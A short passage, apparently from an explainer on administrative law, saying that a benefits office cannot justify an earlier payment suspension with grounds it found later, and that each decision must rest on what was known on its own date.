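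Only the fresh decision can supply grounds that were missing from the start, and those grounds support only that decision. If the official finds undeclared wages on 20 November, the office may have good reason to suspend payments from then on. But it still has to defend the 3 November suspension based on what it knew that day.
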